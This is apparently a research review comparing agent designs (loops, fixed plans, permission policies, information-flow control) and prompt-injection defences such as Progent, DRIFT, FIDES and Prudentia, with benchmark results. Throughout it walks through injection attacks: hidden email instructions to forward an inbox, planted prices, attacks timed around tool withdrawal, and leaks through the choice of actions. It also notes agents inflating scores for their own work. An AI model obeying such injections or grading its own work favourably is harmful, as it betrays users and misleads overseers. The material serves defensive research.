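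Hu has not built or tested this system, and recommends LangGraph's looser graphs for exploratory tasks whose structure becomes clear during the work. Developers can also correct some of these faults without setting the steps in advance, by limiting retries and saving every version of the plan.

### Loop engineering

In June 2026, some developers began to argue that people should stop prompting coding agents one request at a time. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said, "My job is to write loops." Peter Steinberger, who wrote the agent OpenClaw, told developers to design loops that prompt their agents. Osmani (2026) quoted both in *Loop Engineering*, which gave the practice its name.

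These loops run outside the agent loop and start it repeatedly. In one that Osmani uses, software starts an agent every morning to read the previous day's test failures, the open issues and the recent changes, and list what needs doing. For each item worth fixing, another agent drafts a fix in a separate copy of the code, and a third reviews it. The system then submits the fix for merging and refers anything it can't handle to Osmani. A file records what the agents have tried, so the next morning's run can continue from there.

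The information argument also applies to a series of runs. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) defines loop engineering by the continuous use of results to steer a task, rather than by repetition. After a failed test, the agent might revise the code, inspect a dependency, restore an earlier version, ask for help or stop. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, concludes that a loop is worth building only if the result of one turn changes the next action. Otherwise, a scheduled prompt does the same job.

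Many so-called loops may fail that test. In a study also titled *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) report that some engineers dismiss the practice as "a renamed cron job" (cron is the standard tool for running programs on a schedule). Most of the loops the researchers confirmed in open-source projects responded to events such as a newly proposed code change, usually by reviewing it, and one review need not affect the next.

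Loop engineering also involves more fixed structure than the slogans suggest. Osmani's morning routine has stages in a set order, and the agents have discretion within them. Macedo classified 50 published loops by hand and found that 70% relied mainly on fixed checks, such as comparing an output with a known correct one or applying formatting rules. He also found that 74% specified when the loop should end, and that a person had to start 78% of them. The practice mainly makes agents more independent of human approval, because nobody reads each result before the next prompt.

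Mistakes can therefore continue for longer before anyone notices. Lulla and colleagues found reports of loops that endlessly attempted fixes, and of one loop for repairing failed builds that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. Some loops proposed more changes overnight than a team could properly review. Macedo recommends a spending limit, a rule that stops the loop after several rounds without progress, and a record of the cost per accepted change. The agent that does the work should not also check it, because a model may give its own work rising scores while the quality stays the same.

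Developers have reported large benefits, including about 1,300 agent-written code changes a week at Stripe, but Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence for such claims. They have designed a controlled experiment on how goals and feedback affect coding agents, but have not yet run it.

In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) reports that loops did well at translating code between programming languages, searching for ways to make programs faster, and scanning for security flaws. These tasks either transform existing code or produce findings and experiments that nobody needs to maintain.

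Ronacher had much less success with code meant to last. When something fails, models tend to add a local safeguard instead of redesigning the program so that the failure can't happen. Over many rounds, the program looks more robust but becomes harder to understand. Ronacher judged that agents working uninterrupted for half an hour or more in mid-2026 wrote worse code than people and agents had written together the previous autumn. An agent can respond sensibly to each new result and still make the whole program worse, so feedback at every step does not replace an overall design.

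## The case for limiting permissions and data flows instead of steps

The AgentX engineers let their agent choose its own order of work but kept fixed limits on its permissions, its budget and the delivery of its proposals. Some security researchers would build agents in general this way, with the model choosing each step and software checking every action against a policy. An agent repairing failing tests could then read code, patch it and rerun the tests in any order, but it could not send the source code to an outside address.

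### Plans and policies

Xiang and colleagues distinguish a plan, which describes how an agent may complete a task, from a policy, which describes what the agent may do along the way. A policy π takes a step, together with what has happened so far, and returns 1 if the agent may take that step. The policy permits a plan (e₁, …, e_T) if π(eₜ) = 1 for every step. The permitted plans form a subset P_π of the set P of all possible plans.

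An enforced plan is the special case in which P_π contains only one plan. Suppose an agent has five tools and a task takes three tool calls. Ignoring the inputs to each tool, there are 5³ = 125 possible sequences. An enforced plan permits one of them, while a policy that only forbids sending email permits 4³ = 64, including many that nobody thought of. If a billing service has moved to a new address, an agent under a policy can look it up and try again, provided the policy allows both actions.

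The same flexibility makes the agent harder to predict. The policy shows what the agent cannot do, but not which of the 64 sequences it will choose. An attacker whose injected instruction reaches the model can also influence which one it chooses. An enforced plan would stop even harmful actions that nobody foresaw, whereas a policy stops only those its rules cover.

Policies vary in how much they restrict. A rule might stop an agent from opening any file that its user can't open, limit it to the tools one task needs, or allow money transfers only to verified contacts. Developers can write some of these rules once for all tasks, but others depend on the request or on what the agent finds.

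### Why the rules may have to change during a task

Xiang and colleagues argue that both plans and policies must often change during a task. They also argue that some security decisions need a language model, though one given very little information and very little to decide, and that a person must be involved when a request is ambiguous.

Supporters of agent loops make the case for changing plans. To show why policies must change too, Xiang and colleagues examine a rule from CaMeL, a defence that combines a fixed plan with policies. Roughly, the rule allows a money transfer only if the recipient's details came from the user and the recipient is allowed to see everything in the transfer. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the recipient's details may come from the bill, in which case the rule blocks a legitimate payment. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for flowers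 from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price online, where an attacker could have planted a higher one. The rule doesn't check where the amount came from, so it would allow the inflated payment.

Writing a new policy for each task helps, but the system may not have enough information at the start. A developer might ask an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent discovers that the crash happens only on the live system and that the evidence is in a log file there, which the initial policy didn't cover. It can't tell which other files it needs until it reads the log. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to add a new colleague to the right Slack channels, but the colleague's username and the list of channels are in a message the agent hasn't read yet.

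However, if what an agent reads can change its policy, an attacker may also be able to change that policy. The system then has to distinguish useful changes from malicious ones, and both may arrive in the same email.

### How Progent and DRIFT update their rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, separate changes that grant permissions from changes that remove them. Progent's policies are lists of rules about tools and their inputs, and anything the rules don't allow is blocked. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the task goes on. In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says:

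1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes allowing three more tools, for reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
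4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model, it proposes allowing the agent to send email. That would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.
5. The agent tries to forward the inbox anyway. Progent blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Progent does not rely on a language model to decide whether a policy update is an expansion. It uses an SMT solver, a program that solves logical problems, to check whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new policy allows. If it did, the update is a narrowing. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the updates.

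In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with Progent, compared with 39.9% without a defence, and the agent completed about as many tasks either way. But Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion, to represent a careless user. The low attack rate therefore reflects how rarely the model proposed harmful permissions, rather than the protection that approval is meant to add. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

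The solver can show that an update grants new permissions, but it can't determine whether the agent should have them. In the example, the approver has to accept the expansion in step 2 and refuse the one in step 4, even though text in an email prompted both.

Earlier versions of Progent had no such check. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an attacker could still mislead the model into loosening the rules, although the attack had to succeed at two prompts, one for deciding whether to update the policy and one for writing the update. Xiang and colleagues made a similar criticism in March 2026. The solver in the May 2026 version addresses this criticism only if someone rejects the bad expansions.

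*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plan but lets the agent depart from it. Before the agent reads anything, a model writes the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their inputs. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, an injected instruction to book one from London to New York fails the checklist. DRIFT allows unplanned calls that only read data. If an unplanned call changes data or affects outsiders, a model judges whether it fits the user's request, and the system asks the user if it doesn't. Another model removes conflicting instructions from tool results before the agent stores them. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, DRIFT cut the rate of successful attacks from 30.7% to 1.4%.

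Reading can cause harm. In Dongol's example, the attack on Alice's account number works by opening a web page, which a model might well class as reading. DRIFT also relies on models to judge unplanned calls and remove injected text, and Xiang and colleagues expect that attackers who adapt to the defence will mislead these models. AgentDojo results are weak evidence about this danger because the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance. Xiang and colleagues also note that only 6 of its 97 tasks need replanning or a policy update, so good scores don't show much about how either system handles dynamic tasks.

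Xiang and colleagues nevertheless think some security decisions need a model. After the billing service moves, no simple rule can determine whether a new address is the real replacement or a risky new source of data. They would give a model a structured record of the proposed change to judge, but not the web page that prompted it. A model could also write a small checking program for a step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program would accept only a number from the matching table cell and ignore all other text on the page. They concede that relying on a model's judgment rules out a complete guarantee, and aim to defeat easy attacks and make the rest difficult.

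Some requests would need a person even if the model were perfect. Only the user knows which emails count as "urgent". A bug report may tell the developer to download and run a script to reproduce the problem. That instruction is relevant to the task but could be an attack, and human developers fall for such attacks too. Xiang and colleagues suggest that agents ask such questions at the start and learn users' preferences, so they interrupt less often later.

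### Information-flow control

Progent and DRIFT mainly check which tool an agent calls and with what inputs. Information-flow control also tracks where the data that influenced each call came from. Its rules can stay the same throughout a task because the labels on the data determine what the agent may do next.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result takes the join of the labels, which is the least restrictive label that keeps every source's restrictions. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.

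Suppose Ana's agent reads an internal budget and an email from a supplier named Dev, and then writes a summary of both:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Trusted | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Dev's email | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Dev |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |

The software can't detect which parts of the input influenced the model, so it gives the summary these labels regardless of content. It also applies them to every action the model proposes after reading both documents.

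Two rules then determine what the agent may do. The trusted-action rule allows an action only if the decision to take it was based on trusted data. The permitted-flow rule allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. In the tests described below, a tool that sends data out had to satisfy at least one of these rules, and other consequential actions had to satisfy the trusted-action rule.

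Ana's agent can therefore send the summary to Ben. If it tries to send the summary to Dev, the software blocks the call because Dev isn't allowed to read the budget. The software does this whether Dev's email contained an injection or the model chose the wrong recipient. The software also stops the agent from paying Dev, because the untrusted email could have influenced the decision to pay.

But Ana may have asked for that payment. Once an ordinary agent loop reads one untrusted email, the trusted-action rule blocks every consequential action that follows. With no attacks, GPT-4o completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without these rules and 37.5% with them.

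### How FIDES hides untrusted data

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to reduce this loss. It stores untrusted data in variables and shows the planning model only their names. If a user asks for a summary of their three latest emails as a Slack message, the agent works as follows:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text and returns a variable name, such as #emails.
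2. The planning model asks a second, isolated model to summarize #emails. The isolated model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable, #summary.
3. The planning model calls the Slack tool with #summary as the message. FIDES fills in the text when the call runs.

The planning model never reads the emails, so its decision to send the message is based on trusted data. An injection could still make the summary wrong, as it could under a fixed plan. Unlike a planner that writes every step in advance, the FIDES planner chooses each step after seeing all trusted results so far, so it can respond to an error message or a trusted calendar entry.

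Hiding the data works for static tasks, which Costa and colleagues call data-independent. For some dynamic tasks, the planner can query the isolated model and restrict the form of the answer. If the user wants a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the isolated model returns only a yes or no to the planner. That answer can't contain an instruction to forward the inbox, although an attacker could still cause or prevent the calendar event. Because restricted answers derive from untrusted text, the rules must make an exception for them. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers.

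For other dynamic tasks, such as carrying out everything on a to-do list, the planner has to read the text itself. FIDES lets it open the variable holding the list, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted, and the trusted-action rule applies to everything it does afterwards. The agent can still replan in response to outside text, but it can no longer take consequential actions unsupervised.

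FIDES's rules provide the security guarantee, and hiding data from the planner mainly lets the agent do more within those rules. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, because the planner sometimes opened variables that contained injections. With the rules on, none succeeded. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company labelling its own data would not know where attacks will come from, and a field wrongly marked as trusted could let one through.

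FIDES also lets some information escape through the agent's choice of actions. If an agent sends "1" when a secret condition holds and "0" when it doesn't, neither message contains secret data, but the recipient learns whether the condition holds. Preventing this would mean barring an agent that has read anything confidential from almost every action outsiders can observe, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

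### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of tasks across AgentDojo's four task groups as an ordinary agent without rules, 42% with the rules and 50% with FIDES. These figures suggest that information-flow control greatly reduces how many tasks an agent can complete. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also developed FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions. In earlier studies, defended agents could not get approval, so any action that broke a rule failed, while the undefended agents they were compared with acted as if every action had been approved.

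Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures for comparing agents with and without information-flow control. Both count the actions that need approval. An ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential action, while an agent with information-flow control needs it only for those that break a rule. The first measure, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of approvals across completed tasks. The second, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent completes three tasks out of four, using 0, 1 and 3 approvals. Its load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its completion rate with unlimited approvals is 75%.

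Prudentia is a new agent that builds on FIDES. FIDES's planner is not given the rules, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and lose permission to act. Prudentia gives the model the rule that governs each tool, and requires it to explain why it needs to open a variable and what it will do next. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, endorsing the email replaces ten separate approvals.

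On AgentDojo, without attacks, the agents performed as follows:

| Model | Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one per task | With unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Basic with flow control | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
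| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8% | 62.9% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | Basic with flow control | 42.5% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 68.5% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 19.2 |

With o3-mini, FIDES appears to trail the basic agent by about 12 percentage points in the older kind of comparison, scoring 50.1% against 62.5%. When neither agent may ask for approval, FIDES leads by about 26 points, and when both have unlimited approvals, they score nearly the same. The advantage depends heavily on how many approvals people will give. Prudentia beats the basic agent by 35 points with no approvals but by only 12 with one per task, because many AgentDojo tasks involve a single consequential action.

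The argument also depends on what users would do without the defence. Someone who would otherwise approve every consequential action gains a lot from information-flow control. But many people let agents run without approvals, as experienced Claude Code users do in more than 40% of sessions. With o3-mini, such a user's agent would complete 62.5% of tasks undefended and 50.1% with FIDES, so the user would lose about 12 points of task completion in return for protection against injection.

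Prudentia's results varied with the model. With GPT-5, it needed about 7 approvals in total and completed 72.7% of tasks without any, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 35.1% for the basic agent. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES completed more tasks without approvals than Prudentia, 50.3% against 42.5%. Even with unlimited approvals, both completed fewer tasks than the basic agent. A weakness of the load measure is that it ignores failed tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed only 7.8 approvals, compared with 59.4 for the basic agent, partly because it completed 56% of tasks rather than 72%.

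Because of the extra planning, Prudentia with GPT-4o cost about four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with flow control, depending on the group of tasks. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit while attackers plant instructions in posts and issues. Across four models, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases. None diverted Prudentia, and it never needed an approval. With o4-mini, it completed 73% of the GitLab tasks and 64% of the Reddit tasks, compared with 65% and 36% for the basic agent, which the planted instructions often confused. However, the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, which Prudentia could do without reading untrusted content. WASP therefore does not test the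 dynamic tasks in which information-flow control reduces an agent's autonomy.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The security guarantee also covers only injection, and only if the labels and rules are correct. An agent that misunderstands its user and pays the wrong supplier can satisfy every rule, since no untrusted data influenced its decision. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on the model's own mistakes. Fewer requests may reduce approval fatigue, but an endorsement can permit more than an ordinary approval. If a user endorses an email without noticing an injection in it, the agent can act on that injection without asking again.

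### What the machine-checked proof covers

Dongol proposes preventing leaks by withdrawing risky tools once the agent reads untrusted text. This is FIDES's trusted-action rule with one label for everything the model has read. The computer-checked proof behind Dongol's proposal, from November 2026, covers only agents that follow a plan fixed before they read untrusted text. The proof compares an agent with one that runs the same plan but ignores injections, so it does not apply when the model chooses every call and there is no fixed plan. This excludes the open-ended agents that policies are meant to make safe. Costa and colleagues have a proof for agent loops, but it covers only secrets that the agent sends directly, not what an attacker can infer from its choice of actions.

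Dongol's theorem has other limits besides covering only injections that trigger a single call. It assumes that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys an injection, which excludes a model that decides whether to obey after seeing a secret or a refusal. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so software that refuses every call would pass.

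Dongol also examined 25 small example agents, several of which show how a reasonable-looking policy can fail. If the software withdraws the email tool just after the agent reads an untrusted message, an injection can trigger the tool before it is withdrawn. If the software later restores the tool while the old message is still in the model's context, the model may follow its instructions. Dongol's solution is to restore tools only in a fresh session that doesn't contain the old message.

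Approvals can fail in a similar way. In another example, Alice approves a reply, and the software treats this as permission to use the email tool once. An injection then uses that permission to send her private data, so the software blocks the reply she approved. If her approval covers only the exact message, the agent can send nothing else. An attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether the private data was identical to the approved message.

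## How much task success a fixed plan costs

On AgentDojo, an agent with Progent completed about as many tasks as one without it. This is only limited evidence that tight constraints barely reduce task success, because just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are dynamic. In comparisons on other tasks, the effect ranges from a total loss of task success to a clear gain. The studies differ in their tasks, their definitions of a fixed plan, and the amount of work put into each agent compared.

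### Tasks chosen to need replanning

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that a defence can score well on AgentDojo simply by making the agent stick to its first plan. Their benchmark, also called AgentDyn, has 60 tasks involving shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life, all of which need dynamic planning. Three of the researchers had also worked on DRIFT, one of the defences they tested.

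In some tasks, the agent tries to transfer more than $500, and the bank replies that it has emailed a one-time password. The agent has to open the inbox, find the password and enter it, though the user's request included none of these steps. In others, the agent tries to upload a code change and gets an error message with instructions to either download the latest version first or overwrite it.

The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of separate attack tests in which the attacker succeeded.

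| Defence | What it does | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the loop free | 53% | 62% | 72% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | Starts from a plan and checks departures | 30% | 2% | 28% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Picks the allowed tools from the request | 8% | 2% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates permissions during the task | 7% | 15% | 17% | 1.7% |
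| CaMeL | Runs a program written from the request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI | Scans tool results for injected instructions | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.9% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. This follows almost directly from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks, because a program written from the request can't include steps that only become known later. The result confirms that these tasks need replanning, but it doesn't show how often such tasks come up in practice. It also makes CaMeL's perfect security score less impressive, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit.

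DRIFT's results are more informative because it allows some departures from the plan. With GPT-4o, it completed 18 tasks, compared with 32 for the undefended agent. Its effect on task completion varied greatly between models. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell by 60 percentage points, whereas the open model Qwen3-235B completed 37% of tasks with DRIFT and 23% without it. Each task is worth 1.7 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

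Under attack, undefended GPT-4o completed roughly half the tasks on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so AgentDyn is not simply harder for every agent. Most of the defended versions that Li and colleagues compared completed more than half the tasks on AgentDojo but far fewer on AgentDyn.

However, the benchmarks differ in more than the need to replan. AgentDyn's tasks take an average of 7.1 steps rather than 3.5, and offer the agent 33 tools rather than 20. Every task also requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction in outside text. ProtectAI, which involves no plan, still completed almost nothing because it could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses to the larger set of tools, which made it harder to grant the right permissions. Progent's mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it was blocking almost every useful tool.

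The testing procedure also favoured free agents. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected came up, but nobody was there to answer, so Li and colleagues told them to complete all tasks without asking. Kolluri and colleagues had objected to such comparisons, where an undefended agent acts as if a person had approved everything. In a real product, a constrained agent could ask the user to approve an extra step, such as fetching the password. Some of the 53-point loss would then become extra work for the user instead of failed tasks.

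### Tasks with a known procedure

Fixed steps look much better on tasks where engineers can work out a procedure in advance. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) built fixed workflows for 19 benchmark tasks and compared them with ReAct loops. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same tools, including "pseudo-tools", which look like ordinary tools to the agent but pass a subtask to a model that sees only part of the context. The paper also tested asking the model for an answer in a single call without tools.

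The scores below are mostly accuracy, and the costs are in US dollars per 100 examples.

| Task | Workflow score | Loop score | Single-call score | Workflow cost | Loop cost | Single-call cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH date understanding | 84% | 93% | 52% | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| BBH geometric shapes | 30% | 35% | 53% | 0.63 | 2.40 | 0.07 |
| BBH penguins in a table | 63% | 72% | 93% | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
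| BBH sports understanding | 87% | 88% | 65% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| FinQA (financial calculations) | 75% | 32% | 62% | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 87% | 69% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| MedCalc formulas | 81% | 82% | 60% | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| MedCalc rules | 50% | 47% | 45% | 0.27 | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 68% | 62% | 52% | 0.47 | 1.34 | 0.11 |
| MuSR object placement | 58% | 36% | 35% | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
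| MuSR team allocation | 61% | 49% | 59% | 0.28 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| NaturalPlan calendar | 62% | 46% | 54% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| NaturalPlan meetings | 37% | 23% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| NaturalPlan trips | 21% | 16% | 17% | 0.37 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| RuleArena airlines | 98% | 89% | 41% | 0.97 | 2.40 | 1.12 |
| RuleArena tax | 50% | 15% | 11% | 1.01 | 3.49 | 0.68 |
| RuleArena NBA | 61% | 59% | 67% | 1.49 | 2.95 | 1.42 |
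| Tabular maths problems | 90% | 97% | 87% | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| τ-bench retail (customer service) | 52% | 56% | 11% | 4.75 | 7.03 | 3.50 |
| Average | 64% | 56% | 47% | 0.70 | 1.66 | 0.44 |

The workflow scored higher on 12 tasks and the loop on 7. The workflow also cost less on every task, though only barely on MedAgentBench. Its largest lead was on FinQA, where it scored 75% against the loop's 32% at about an eighth of the cost. The loop's largest lead was 9 points, on the date and penguin tasks. On three tasks, a single call beat both.

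These results overstate the advantage of fixing the steps, because the workflow also contained a procedure that people had worked out. The researchers spent about six weeks developing their workflows and testing them on practice data, while the loop received a default prompt generated from a description of the task and had to find its own procedure. Knowing the procedure helps even without fixed steps. When Kumar and colleagues tuned the prompts for single calls, the average score was 56% if the prompts could suggest a procedure and 50% if they couldn't.

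The loop also did better with new pseudo-tools that software derived from records of earlier runs. In a further test on eight tasks, it scored an average of 54% with these, compared with 44% with the hand-built ones. With the derived tools, the loop nearly matched the hand-built workflow's 55%, but it cost $11.17 per 100 examples, compared with $0.49 for the workflow.

Many of the 19 tasks also gave a loop little opportunity to benefit from replanning. When Kumar and colleagues had a model write new workflows, it wrote ordinary code that could do three of the tasks without calling a model. These tasks need no replanning, because a short program can solve them from the original input. One such program scored 100% on planning meetings, where the hand-built workflow had scored 37%.

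The customer-service task is closer to live work because the agent has to deal with a user as well as its tools. The loop scored 4 points higher than the workflow on this task, even though the workflow was not a single fixed sequence. A model sorted requests and sent them to different versions of the workflow.

A plan that a model writes for one request doesn't benefit from weeks of engineering. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested such plans on questions that require looking up facts in a knowledge base or Wikipedia. For the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?", the plan is to look up Google's headcount, find Instagram's parent company, look up its headcount, and compare the two. The planner can write this without knowing who owns Instagram.

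One agent wrote a full plan and changed it only when a step failed, while the other chose one step at a time. Both received nearly identical prompts and the same worked examples, so this comparison avoids the unequal effort in the workflow study. Across five datasets and four models, the two agents' accuracy differed by less than 4 points in 17 of 20 comparisons. The planning agent was more accurate in 11 of the 20 and led by an average of 1.6 points. The step-by-step agent used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens, because it had to reread the instructions and tool descriptions before each action.

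The full plan had its largest leads, 15 and 17 points, with Gemini-3-Flash. Working step by step, this model often repeated a call that had just failed. On one set of knowledge-base questions, it repeated a call at least once in 29% of cases, compared with 2% when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a new plan that reaches the goal makes a model reconsider its strategy instead of retrying the last action.

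Poor search results also hurt the same model more when it worked step by step. When the researchers limited the search tool to its top document, the step-by-step agent lost 19 points on the Wikipedia questions and the planning agent lost about 7. Feedback after every step therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will recover better.

But these plans were not strictly fixed, because the agent could write a new one if a lookup returned nothing valid, and it could retry up to eight times. A security design such as Girrens and Wang's would stop at the first failure. Otani and colleagues show that an agent doesn't need to reconsider after every successful lookup, but their study doesn't measure how much task success an agent loses if it can never reconsider. They also expect that working step by step may still be better for exploratory tasks.

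### Households, websites and software repairs

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, did test plans whose steps could not change. They used three open models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld is the household game from the original ReAct tests, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real problems in open-source software. The researchers compared six designs:

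- **Loop:** the agent chooses one action at a time without declaring a plan.
- **Prompted plan:** the agent writes a plan, which then goes into the prompt of an ordinary loop.
- **Fixed plan:** the agent writes a complete plan and cannot change the steps.
- **Sequential:** the agent can revise the remaining steps after each result.
- **Hierarchical:** one model splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
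- **Search:** the agent writes up to four plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a model then judges which attempt went best.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each design completed, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Loop | Prompted plan | Fixed plan | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
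| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
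| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

The fixed plan beat the plain loop in 7 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model. With DeepSeek-V4, it scored about 12 points higher on ALFWorld and about 8 points lower on WebArena. Much of its overall advantage came from Gemma 4. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the fixed plan raised task success by 15 points with Gemma 4, by 4 points with Qwen3.6, and by almost nothing with DeepSeek-V4. Gemma 4's plain loop completed only 11% of ALFWorld tasks, which left a lot of room for improvement.

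Comparing the fixed plan with the sequential design comes closest to isolating the value of replanning. The sequential agent did better in 7 of the 12 combinations, but its average lead was about one point. It led by 4 to 11 points on ALFWorld. With Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, it did worse than the fixed plan on SWE-bench.

The difference may be small partly because the plans were coarse. Under the definition Oota and colleagues gave their models, an agent with a fixed plan can still use what it observes to work out how to carry out the current step. For a step such as "take mug from countertop", the agent still has to find out which countertop has the mug. CaMeL's program gives the agent much less freedom to decide how to carry out a step, so its score of zero on AgentDyn does not contradict these results.

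The SWE-bench figures are especially weak evidence about fixed plans. Each agent could take at most 24 actions. In the runs for which the researchers measured progress, DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of only 1.4 of its 4.8 planned steps and finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks. Yet the fixed-plan design solved 37% of the problems, so nearly all the successful repairs came from runs that never finished the plan. These figures therefore can't show that a planner can specify a repair in advance. On ALFWorld, the same model finished the whole plan in 59% of tasks.

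The fixed plan was the best of the six designs in only one combination, Gemma 4 on Mind2Web. Search or the hierarchical design usually did best, but both generally used more compute than a loop. Search made an average of 3.35 attempts per task. To see how much the extra attempts mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the plain loop three times and had the same judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4, this raised the loop's score from 44% to 53%, still below search's 92%. On SWE-bench, the repeated loop did slightly better than search.

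Search also restarts the environment before each attempt, which is easy in a benchmark but often impossible in real work. An agent can't try four ways of paying a supplier and keep the one that went best. The study's headline improvement on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, comes from comparing search with one attempt by a loop that had a plan in its prompt, so it is weak evidence about the benefit of fixing a single plan.

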